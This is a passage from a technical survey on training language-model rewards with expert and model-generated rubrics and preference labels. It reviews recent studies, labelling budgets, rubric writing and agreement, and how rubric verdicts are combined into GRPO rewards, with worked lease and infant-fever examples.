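Selecting 100 answers for the lawyers leaves 9,900 without a judgement, and a model can label those. *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda, Wang and colleagues, first released in 2024, is an early example and describes a method for learning which comparisons should go to people and which to a model. Ding and colleagues also divide the labelling this way. Their policies, trained on 20% true labels and 80% model labels, achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement expected from using only true labels, compared with 40% to 49% for selection by uncertainty. In absolute terms, though, their method beat the strongest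 alternative by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) also targets confident errors. The model answers each question several times, and its consistency is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. An oracle, or source of correct labels, labels the questions with low consistency. It also labels the high-consistency questions whose internal representations lie furthest from those of questions the model has already answered correctly. The model labels the rest itself. In one set of runs on grade-school mathematics, four rounds raised accuracy from 23.53% to 43.58%, compared with 36.56% for selection by entropy and 34.57% for random selection. Some of that lead may come from the self-labelled data and new questions that CoAct generates, which the other methods lacked.

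Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on what model labels can add. If N_o is the number of correct labels, N_m the number of model labels and ε the model's error rate, then adding the model labels shrinks the policy's distance from the best possible policy by a factor of at least

√(1 + N_m(1 − 2ε)² / N_o)

With 100 expert labels and 1,000 model labels of which 20% are wrong, the factor is about 2.1. The proof assumes that errors are random and equally likely in both directions. A model that always misreads break clauses violates this assumption, and more of its labels would only reinforce the mistake.

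Expert labels can also directly improve the labels a model produces. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) finds human-labelled pairs similar to each new pair and includes them as examples in the prompt for the models that label it. When several experts are available, the developer also has to decide whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats choosing the comparison and choosing the annotator as one problem, because annotators differ in reliability.

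### Full labels or cheaper comparisons

A budget can also buy different kinds of judgement. A doctor might need ten minutes to give a patient an exact risk score, but only one minute to say which of two model estimates is closer. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, developed Preference-Calibrated Active Learning to split a budget between the two. If a comparison costs 1 and a full label costs ρ, the budget B limits the numbers bought:

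ρ × n_full + n_comparison ≤ B

With ρ = 10 and B = 1,000, the developer can buy 100 full labels, or 60 full labels and 400 comparisons.

The method first uses a batch of fully labelled cases to estimate how much each type of judgement would reduce the variance of the final estimate. It then assigns every other case probabilities of receiving a full label, a comparison or nothing, set to minimise the variance within the budget. The final estimate weights each full label by the inverse of its probability of selection, so that the types of case chosen most often do not dominate. The comparisons and the models' own estimates reduce the remaining noise.

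In a simpler version, every case has the same three probabilities. The best split then includes comparisons if

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

where e₁ measures the information in a full label, e₂ the information in a comparison and e₃ the information in the model estimates alone. If these are 10, 4 and 2, the right-hand side is 4, so comparisons are worth buying when a full label costs more than four times as much. They cannot replace full labels altogether. If the models estimate a risk at 10% and 20% and the doctor says that 10% is closer, the true risk could be 2% or 14%. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance grows without limit as the share of full labels approaches zero, provided that full labels contain information that comparisons lack.

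The method's main guarantee is that, with enough data, its estimate is essentially at least as precise as one obtained by spending the whole budget on full labels for random cases. This holds even if some of the method's auxiliary models fit badly. However, the guarantee assumes that every case has a true label and that the expert's comparison follows from it without error. Risk scores may come close to meeting these assumptions, but two good lawyers can prefer different memos. The guarantee also applies only to the variance of an estimated quantity, such as an average or a regression coefficient, and does not cover how well a reward model or policy trained on the labels would perform.

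Dong and colleagues tested the method on the link between hedging words and politeness in online requests. The method gave narrower confidence intervals than full labels alone, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But the researchers computed the comparisons from existing politeness scores instead of asking people to make them. The initial batch contained 1,000 scored requests, ten times the entire budget for the lease answers.

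### From 100 expert judgements to a reward

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard used limited expert input differently. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, they collected expert judgements on about 100 cases and the reasons for them, then turned the reasons into a rubric that could score any number of new cases. The policy they trained rewrites a user's question into a search query. A fixed search system then retrieves passages, and another fixed model answers from them.

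The 100 pairs of question and rewrite formed a stratified sample. It included rewrites that changed the question and ones that copied it, and searches that found the answer and ones that missed it. Annotators saw the question, the rewrite, the correct answer and the retrieved passages. They graded from 0 to 2 how well the passages answered the question, and explained their grade on four aspects of the rewrite, also from 0 to 2. These aspects became the criteria:

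| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the user's intended question | 0.35 |
| Keeps or adds the key names, dates and terms | 0.25 |
| Is specific enough to find the right passages | 0.25 |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 0.15 |

A language model with fixed weights acts as the grader and gives each criterion a score s_c of 0, 1 or 2. The rubric reward is Σ w_c × s_c / 2, so scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 give 0.75. The full reward mixes this with an automatic retrieval score:

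R = a × R_retrieval + (1 − a) × R_rubric

Bansal and colleagues tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for a. The retrieval score rises when more of the top passages contain the correct answer and when those passages rank higher, and it drops if the rewrite omits words from the question or is badly formed.

Before training, the team checked whether the grader's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones as the annotators had. The check used the same 100 pairs that had supplied the reasons for the criteria and the examples for the grader's prompt, so it was not an independent test, although the team calls the annotators' labels "held-out". They also report no agreement figure. An independent test would need a fair number of new pairs, since with 30 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

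### When a binary reward gives no signal

The retrieval task also allows a simpler reward, which is 1 if the search finds the answer among its top results and 0 otherwise. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal. If each of G rewrites succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance of no signal is

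p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a hard question with p = 0.1 and a group of G = 8, the chance of no signal is 0.1^8 + 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43. Groups of 16 would lower it to 0.19 but double the number of rewrites. Very easy questions have the same problem. At p = 0.99, the chance for a group of eight is 0.92.

Before training, the binary reward varied within only 6.5% of groups. Bansal and colleagues report that all eight rewrites failed in 18.34% of groups. If the two measurements are comparable, all eight succeeded in about three-quarters of groups, so most of the lost signal came from questions that were too easy, although the paper stresses the hard ones. With the rubric, about 44% of groups had usable signal, which is a large improvement, but the policy still could not learn from more than half of the groups.

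### What the rubric added

The table gives the main results. Recall@3 is the share of questions for which the top three passages include the answer. MRR@3 is the average across questions of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that includes the answer, or 0 if none of the top three does. DeepRetrieval is an earlier method whose reward rises in steps with recall.

| Reward | Groups with signal | Recall@3 | MRR@3 |
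|---|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | – | 71.91% | 0.6296 |
| Binary | 6.5% | 67.96% | 0.5885 |
| DeepRetrieval | 17.5% | 68.54% | 0.5929 |
| Retrieval score only | 41.4% | 71.94% | 0.6296 |
| With rubric, a = 0.85 | 44.6% | 74.00% | 0.6551 |
| With rubric, a = 0.70 | 43.9% | 73.62% | 0.6499 |
| With rubric, a = 0.55 | 44.1% | 73.92% | 0.6555 |

Bansal and colleagues report gains over the binary reward of up to 6 percentage points in Recall@3 and 6.7 in MRR@3, but the rewriter trained with the binary reward did worse than leaving the question unchanged. Compared with the original question, the best gains were 2.09 points in Recall@3 and 2.6 in MRR@3. Recall for the top ten passages rose by only 0.62 points.

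The retrieval score accounts for over 90% of the increase in groups with signal and about 4 of the 6 points gained in Recall@3. Those 4 points only brought the rewriter back to the level of the original question, so all of the improvement over not rewriting came from the 2 points the rubric added. The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the training setup. When the team trained on the top ten passages and tested on the top three, recall fell by 2.96 points with the retrieval score alone and by at most 0.42 with the rubric.

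The comparison with the binary reward is not entirely fair, because the team resampled groups without signal for the richer rewards but not for the binary one. Comparing the retrieval score with and without the rubric avoids this problem. Two graders that had no part in training also scored the final answers slightly higher with the rubric, at an average of 0.755 against 0.743. Each result seems to come from a single training run.

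The experiment used Natural Questions, a public collection of general search questions with correct answers, and no financial documents. The retrieval score, which made up at least 55% of the reward, depends on those answers to determine whether a passage is useful. A firm without correct answers to questions about its own documents therefore could not use the method unchanged. The team did not train with the rubric alone, which would have been the closest test of that situation.

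The study also does not show how much the experts contributed. Finance specialists have no special authority on general search questions, and Bansal and colleagues describe the rubric in the printed prompt as a "domain-general" pilot version, to be replaced in an expert field. A language model could probably have written four similar criteria without seeing any of the 100 judgements, but the team did not test such a rubric.

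## Who writes the criteria, experts or models

The team at Vanguard scored every search query against the same four criteria. That works less well for medical answers. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "contains correct information", trained a weaker model than rubrics written for each prompt. A good reply about chest pain has to contain different things from a good reply about a lease, so each prompt needs its own rubric, often with ten to thirty criteria. A training set may need thousands of these rubrics. Specialists are the natural choice to write them, but a language model can draft one in seconds, and studies disagree about how much quality a developer loses by using model-written rubrics.

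### How an expert writes a rubric

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at the data company Surge AI wrote rubrics for 1,075 prompts, mostly office tasks such as business writing and scheduling. Before writing criteria, each expert reads several models' answers and restates in their own words what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. An expert who took the request literally would reward beginners' vocabulary lists, and a policy trained on that rubric would learn to ignore the rest of the message.

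The author then drafts the criteria. Mehta and colleagues aim for the smallest unit that still means something, and warn that following the usual advice to test exactly one thing per criterion to the letter makes the reward worse. Suppose a tenant asks how to leave a lease early, and the break notice must reach the landlord by 14 March. An answer that gives 14 April can meet the three criteria "gives a date", "mentions notice to the landlord" and "says that the deadline is binding", but it earns nothing under the single criterion "says that the notice must reach the landlord by 14 March". The single criterion also includes the correct date, as Mehta and colleagues recommend for all factual criteria, so the grader can check the answer without working out the deadline.

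Next come the weights. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had lawyers and finance professionals choose one of six severity levels for each criterion, and only then a number within that level. The levels run from "critically important" (8 to 10) to "critically detrimental" (−10 to −8). The researchers say that choosing the level first makes the weights less noisy. A rubric for the tenant's question might look like this:

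| Criterion | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the notice must reach the landlord by 14 March | Critically important | 9 |
| Warns that unpaid rent could invalidate the notice | Important | 6 |
| Suggests a delivery method that leaves proof | Slightly important | 2 |
| Advises the tenant to stop paying rent | Critically detrimental | −9 |

An answer that gives the right date and a sensible delivery method but also tells the tenant to stop paying rent gets 9 + 2 − 9 = 2 points out of a possible 17. Without the penalty, it would get 11. Negative criteria also discourage padding. One in PRBench deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

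At Surge AI, a second expert then reviews the work independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreements.

Each criterion also has to work with the grader. The author marks a reference answer by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the wording may be ambiguous, and the author revises it. The author then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the grader's verdict flips too. For the lease, the author could change 14 March to 14 April. A grader that checks only whether a date is present would still mark the criterion as met, which would reveal the error to the author.

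Mehta and colleagues found a less predictable problem when a grader applying the criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration" flagged the words "his heart". The criterion's author rewrote it to specify poetic alliteration, meaning repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. The grader then gave the right verdict both when a poem met the criterion and when it didn't.

This check is sensible and easy to run, but it is not strict. A grader that gets each verdict right 80% of the time, independently, would pass both halves of the check 64% of the time. The result applies only to the grader tested, so a developer who switches to another model should repeat the check. The check also can't reveal criteria missing from the rubric.

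Surge AI also tested the prompts on a leading model, aiming for tasks that models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. By June 2026, the best model on the public leaderboard met every criterion on 40.4% of the 75 public prompts. Long rubrics make complete success rare. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would meet all the criteria in a 20-item rubric only 36% of the time. But it would still earn partial credit for its other answers, so the reward would seldom be the same for a whole group of answers.

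### Three benchmarks with expert criteria

The best-known expert rubrics come from benchmarks, which developers built to test models but can also use for training. Besides HealthBench and PRBench, these include *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on long reports in science and business.

| | HealthBench | PRBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Health | Law and finance | Chemistry, physics, finance and consulting |
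| Experts | 262 physicians | 182 professionals | 38 professionals |
| Tasks | 5,000 | 1,100 | 80 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | about 2,450 |
| Average criteria per task | 10 | 18 | 31 |

Most of the criteria in HealthBench, the broadest example, apply to a single conversation, and one physician's habits can influence them. HealthBench therefore also has a small set of consensus criteria for recurring situations, such as a patient who may need emergency care. These apply to a conversation only if several physicians agreed they should. Consensus criteria protect against one doctor's habits, but they cannot cover the details that make a case unusual, which are a large part of what a specialist knows.

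PRBench asked experts for questions from their own work or from their clients. The legal experts all had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. They wrote 47% of the legal questions and 26% of the finance questions from the point of view of a non-expert. PRBench encouraged them to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, because two lawyers could otherwise write conflicting criteria for the same question and both be right.

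ProfBench has few tasks because each one is large. Experts wrote prompts like those they might give a junior colleague, each calling for a report of several pages. The expert who wrote the prompt then wrote 15 to 60 criteria, justified each one and applied them to reports from three models, which took 10 to 20 hours per task. Wang and colleagues banned language models at every stage, which makes ProfBench a cleaner example of purely human criteria than many later datasets.

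### What it means when a second expert agrees

Once the PRBench rubrics were finished, independent experts marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Each rubric has about 18, so the experts disputed roughly one per rubric on average.

The figure does not show that the rubrics are complete. A lawyer who reads the criterion "warns that unpaid rent could invalidate the notice" will probably agree with it, but she may not notice that the rubric omits the tenant's subtenant, because she is checking a list, not writing one. Writing her own, she might have given the criterion a weight of 3 instead of 6, or not thought of it. A stricter test would be to have two experts write rubrics for the same prompt separately and count the criteria they share.

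For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) started with 282 questions that patients and relatives had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Two oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) separately wrote a rubric for each question. A language model merged the criteria that meant the same thing and retained those that only one fellow had written. A third fellow then decided which criteria to keep. The final rubrics are therefore less likely to miss something important than if one fellow had written them and another had approved them.

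Experts can also accept a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. On 101 PRBench tasks, two experts marking the same answers reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.589. The oncology fellows reached 0.518 on 424 criteria. Two lawyers may both want an answer to explain a risk clearly but disagree about whether a particular explanation is clear, and then a grader can't agree with both.

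Agreement was much higher in ProfBench, with a kappa of 0.912 across 1,127 verdicts (using Fleiss' version, which allows for more than two raters). Its criteria may be easier to apply. One is whether a report states that a fund's credit rating could suffer if the fund broke its own liquidity policy, and most readers would agree on whether that statement is there. Reviewers had also sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement, so few vague ones probably remained. That figure describes drafts, while the 93.9% in PRBench describes finished rubrics, so the two don't conflict. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the better agreement. Criteria precise enough for any reader to check may also miss the judgement that a client pays for.

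### Generated rubrics with a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria from a question and a reference answer. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood had become dangerously acidic. The reference answer included a formula that gave 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but recommended starting with about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. The model wrote separate criteria for the formula, the dose and the reason for caution.

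To write this rubric, the model only had to identify the dose as the important part of the answer, not work out the right dose itself. If the reference answer were wrong, the rubric would reward the same mistake. And if another doctor had a sound reason to start with 100 units, her answer would lose points on an essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues tell the model that the reference answer may not be exhaustive, which at best reduces the problem.

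One study directly compared model-generated and human-written rubrics on HealthBench. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the prompts and used the physicians' criteria to test the model on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Generated rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
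| One overall score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| One overall score from 1 to 10, without a reference answer | 23.9% |

Rubrics generated with a reference answer did as well as the physicians' rubrics. This is impressive because the physicians' rubrics had the advantage of coming from the same project as the test criteria and following the same conventions. But the generated rubrics' 1.1-point lead is no reason to prefer them. A very similar setup scored 37.2% elsewhere in the same paper, so differences of about a point probably mean little.

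The effect of removing the reference answer is harder to judge. Removing it lowered the score by 3.9 points here, and Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, but their other results make the case look weaker. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the trained model scored 34.2%, close to the result with the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from the other five models they tried led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. Even the lowest of these was about 7 points above the result of training with a plain 1-to-10 score and no reference answer. On this evidence, having a rubric for each prompt matters more than who writes it, and a reference answer adds a smaller benefit.

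A separate comparison tested which parts of the generated rubrics mattered. The full rubrics scored 37.2%. The score was the same without the negative criteria, rose to 38.8% without the importance labels, and fell to 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the negative criteria didn't help because the model that wrote them could not predict which mistakes other models would make, and they note that such predictions often take human experience. A lawyer who has seen tenants lose their break rights over unpaid rent knows which warning to look for, so these results provide little evidence about penalties that experts write.

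In the grader test described earlier, where models had to choose approved answers over altered ones, rubrics written without a reference answer also helped less than those written with one. The comparison was a little unfair if the reference answers were the same approved answers, as seems likely, because an answer will usually score well on a rubric based on it.

### Choosing between two close answers

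In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger case against generated rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets that recorded which answer people preferred. They favoured pairs likely to mislead a grader, for example because the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, looked better organised or sounded more confident.

Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics, typically with four to six yes/no criteria each. They saw only the user's request, not the two answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to the winner. Two annotators wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria that had consensus. Seven language models then chose between the answers without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

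| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human over own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 27.3\* |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

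\* As published; the two accuracies differ by 28.3.

The average gain is about 26 points, and the strongest models gained nearly as much as the weakest. Human judges also did better with human rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, they chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 61% with generated rubrics and 50% for guessing. So the problem is mainly the criteria, not the grader's ability to apply them.

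The generated rubric fails on a personal finance question that asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that invents a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks. In another example, a user wants a program that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric gives credit for admitting that this is unrealistic, while the generated one requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned.

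This weakness is more serious in safety. With generated rubrics, most of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested chose correctly on only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, well below chance. With human rubrics, the best methods exceeded 90%. When a request was harmful, the generated criteria often listed everything the user had asked for, so the answer that complied scored higher than the one that refused.

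Zhang and colleagues compared generated rubrics with human ones, criterion by criterion. Five generation methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The researchers call these unmatched criteria "hallucinated", which is too harsh, since a human list of five can omit a useful criterion. But the human criteria that the methods missed evidently mattered. Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4% of the time with just two randomly chosen human criteria, far more often than with its own full rubric.

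These results do not show that a model would do 26 points worse than a doctor or a lawyer. The annotators had backgrounds in computer science and language model evaluation, and the prompts covered general chat, instructions, science, coding and safety. The pairs were also unusually deceptive, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. In a specialised field, the gap could be larger or smaller. A doctor might know criteria that no model would think of, or a model might do better because medical guidelines already spell out what a good answer contains.

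### Better ways to generate criteria

Using more compute to generate rubrics did not help by itself. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4. Newer methods therefore test each criterion on actual answers and keep the criteria that separate good answers from bad ones.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, do this without any human labels. They collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weaker one, and calculate for each criterion

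edge = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The method drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then looks for gaps, in part by having one model write an answer that meets every criterion so far and a second model, which sees only the question and that answer, point out what is missing. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy.

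Tkachenko and colleagues report that the resulting rubrics ranked answers 9% more like expert rubrics than the best competing generator's rubrics did, across benchmarks that include HealthBench, PRBench and ProfBench. This does not mean that the rubrics equal the experts'. The method also assumes that the stronger model gives better answers. If the stronger model confidently states an outdated rule on break clauses while the weaker one tells the tenant to check, the criterion that rewards checking has a negative edge and the method deletes it.

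The approach in Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, starts from people's preferences. Sun and colleagues argue that models write criteria that describe a good answer, such as clarity and completeness, when they need criteria that separate two close ones. They therefore show a language model many pairs in which the better answer is known, and ask which criterion would tell the two apart. The results go into a shared bank of criteria. For a new prompt x, a small network selects the relevant criteria, and the method compares answers A and B with

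F = Σ α_i(x) × w_i × z_i

Here α_i(x) is the relevance of criterion i to the prompt, w_i is its general importance, and z_i, which ranges from −1.25 to 1.25, records which answer does better on it. If F is positive, A wins. For example, a criterion with α = 0.5, w = 2 and z = 1.25 adds 1.25 to the total, and another with α = 0.5, w = 1 and z = −0.25 subtracts 0.125. With only these two criteria, the total is 1.125 and A wins.

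Training adjusts the relevance and importance values until the preferred answers score higher by a clear margin. Where the method still ranks a pair wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin, a language model writes plausible but inferior answers to the prompt. The method derives new criteria from these answers and discards weak or repetitive criteria. After three rounds, the bank of criteria is frozen, and each new prompt gets six of them.

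On the RubricBench pairs, this raised accuracy from 59.0% with the grader's own rubrics to 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics. The learned criteria matched the human ones on instruction following, did slightly better on general chat, and came within about three points on science and coding. On safety they scored 83.8% against 92.5%. The safety set has only about 80 pairs, so the difference is seven pairs and could partly be chance. But it fits the earlier failures, and Sun and colleagues say human rubrics better capture rare, serious distinctions such as when to refuse.

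Nobody wrote these criteria by hand, but the method learned from 36,591 human preference pairs in HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of the RubricBench test pairs. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the training and test pairs may still reflect similar tastes and kinds of prompt. A developer with only 50 ratings on commercial leases would have far less human judgement to train on.

### Higher scores but similar rankings

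Zhao and colleagues, who compiled the pancreatic cancer questions, gave GPT-5 the same guidelines and sample answers as the oncology fellows and asked it to write its own rubrics. The 22 models they tested scored 17.9 points higher on average under GPT-5's rubrics than under the fellows', but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same.

Language models helped revise the doctors' rubrics, so the comparison is not purely between humans and a machine. A doctor wrote the first version of every rubric. When two graders' scores under a fellow's rubric differed by more than 20 points, a language model rewrote the rubric, and a model also merged the two fellows' criteria. Another doctor approved the final version.

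Because of the higher scores, a hospital that requires 80% could accept a model that the fellows would rate at 65%. Raising every score by the same amount would make no difference to GRPO. But if the increase comes from easy criteria that nearly every answer meets, the scores within a group move closer together and grading errors matter more.

The stable ranking is weak evidence that the rubrics judge single answers well, because it averages over 282 questions. Suppose a rubric picks the better of two models' answers only 60% of the time, about as often as the generated rubrics in RubricBench. If its errors are independent, the probability that the rubric still favours the better model on most of the 282 questions is above 99.9%.

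### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the information available to the rubric's writer. In RubricBench, the models wrote their rubrics from the user's request alone. On HealthBench, the models that wrote rubrics matching the physicians' had a reference answer that clinicians had approved. An expert had already decided what mattered, and the model only had to turn that decision into criteria. The *Support Vector Rubrics* method relied on thousands of preferences for its expertise. Neither of these last two results shows that a model can replace experts in a field where no one has supplied answers or preferences.

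The studies also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted correct choices between two deceptive answers, Gunjal and colleagues measured the quality of a model after training, and Zhao and colleagues compared average scores. The gap between rubrics can be large on the first measure and small on the other two. Training compares several answers to the same prompt, as RubricBench does, but it also averages over thousands of prompts, so many of a generated rubric's errors cancel out if they are random. This may be why rubrics without a reference answer lowered scores by only a few points in Gunjal and colleagues' study.

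Errors in generated rubrics do not cancel out when they all favour the same behaviour. If the rubrics regularly give credit for a calculation based on an invented interest rate, the policy will learn to invent interest rates. Most of the failures that Zhang and colleagues describe are of this kind. They involve requests that should be refused, questioned or narrowed down, where a literal list of requirements rewards the wrong behaviour. Such requests are common in consultations, where patients and clients leave out details such as symptoms and dates.

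Scale AI and Surge AI sell expert-made data to AI developers, so both benefit if developers believe that models need experts. Scale AI employs Gunjal and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues, and Surge AI employs Mehta and colleagues. The two Scale AI papers also share several authors, so they are not fully independent. However, their results do not simply favour the sale of rubrics. On HealthBench, physicians' rubrics did no better than generated ones, and the benefit came from the reference answer, which such a company could also sell. The strongest evidence for human criteria comes from Zhang and colleagues, a team from several universities and the technology company Tencent.

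None of these studies trained one policy on expert rubrics and another on generated rubrics in law or finance, then had independent specialists compare the answers. Until someone does, a mixed approach seems safest. The expert can write a reference answer and a few criteria for what a model is likely to overlook, such as a missing fact, a request it should refuse or dangerous advice. A model can draft the rest. RubricBench offers some support for this, since the generator that recovered the most human criteria (53.8%) started from general criteria chosen by people. An expert would still need to check the draft, and the flip test would show whether the grader applies it correctly.

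## Turning a rubric into a reward and training on it

A rubric is a list of criteria, but GRPO needs a single number for each answer. The developer has to decide how to combine the grader's verdicts into that number, and this choice can change which answers the policy learns to give.

### One training step

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a parent's message that her baby has a fever. The policy writes a group of answers without seeing the rubric. For each answer, the grader receives the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met. A formula turns these verdicts into a reward. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the group's rewards and updates the policy. With 16 answers and 8 criteria, the grader gives 128 verdicts per prompt.

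The update itself works on tokens. For each token in an answer, the algorithm compares its probability under the policy being updated with its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A is the answer's advantage, the algorithm tries to increase the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

as Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, set out. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the policy gains nothing from making a token more than 20% likelier before it writes new answers. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

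Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so the policy gets no direct information about which sentence earned the points. If a high-scoring answer contains a clear warning and a rambling introduction, the update makes both more likely. Over many groups, though, rambling introductions appear in both good and bad answers, while the warning appears mostly in good ones, so training consistently reinforces only the warning.

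### Explicit and implicit aggregation

With explicit aggregation, the grader marks each criterion separately and the reward is the normalised weighted sum

r = Σ w_j × c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale from 0 to 1. It makes no difference to standard GRPO, which removes the scale anyway, but it matters for variants such as Dr. GRPO that keep the scale.

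Exact-answer checking has one criterion with a weight of 1, so the formula reduces to r = c. More criteria allow more possible rewards. A rubric with one criterion of weight 3 and six of weight 1 has ten, from 0/9 to 9/9, so the answers in a group are less likely to all get the same reward.

With implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score:

r = f(prompt, answer, all criteria with their weights)

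Gunjal and colleagues ask the grader for an overall rating from 1 to 10 and rescale it to between 0 and 1. The grader can then give a low rating to an answer with one fatal error, even if it meets every other criterion. But the developer can't see which criterion lowered the rating, or whether the grader applied the weights.

### Penalties

There are two common ways to include a penalty in the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues phrase it positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so an answer that makes the mistake fails to earn the points. They give these criteria a weight of 0.8, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, use negative weights instead and leave them out of the denominator:

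r = Σ w_j × c_j / Σ (positive w_j)

A serious mistake can then push the reward below zero.

Under standard GRPO, the two methods give identical advantages if the verdicts are the same. Positive phrasing adds a constant to every reward in the group and changes the scale, and GRPO removes both. The results differ if the developer clips negative rewards to zero, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The lease rubric in the previous section had 17 positive points and a penalty of 9 for telling the tenant to stop paying rent. An answer that gives this advice and otherwise earns only the 2 points for a delivery method gets −7/17, or −0.41. Clipping raises this to 0, the same reward as an empty answer, so the policy can't learn that the harmful advice is worse than saying nothing. This is most likely to matter early in training, when answers earn few positive points to offset the penalty.

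*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps separate, normalised totals for positive points and penalties. Whichever method developers choose, they have to match the wording of each criterion to the sign of its weight. In one sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, a criterion with a weight of −1 is met when an answer fails to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. A positive weight would reward that omission.

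### The infant with a fever

The invented rubric below shows how a weighted sum can favour the wrong answer. The parent has not said how old the baby is. The four minor items are advice on fluids, clothing, room temperature and taking the baby's temperature.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends urgent medical assessment | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists danger signs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
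| Asks the baby's age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four minor items, 1 point each | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Answer A gets 6/9 and answer B gets 5/9. If these are the only two answers in the group, A has an advantage of +1 and B has an advantage of −1. Training therefore makes A, which lacks the urgent referral, more likely and B, which includes it, less likely. If the group also contains two weaker answers, with rewards of 3/9 and 2/9, the four advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The update then reinforces both A and B, but A twice as strongly.

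The grader made no mistake, and the referral has three times the weight of any other criterion, but B still loses because the minor items add up to 4 points. For B to win, the referral would need a weight above 4, or above 6 if the rubric had two more minor items. An expert who adds harmless criteria to a rubric may therefore weaken the most important one without noticing.

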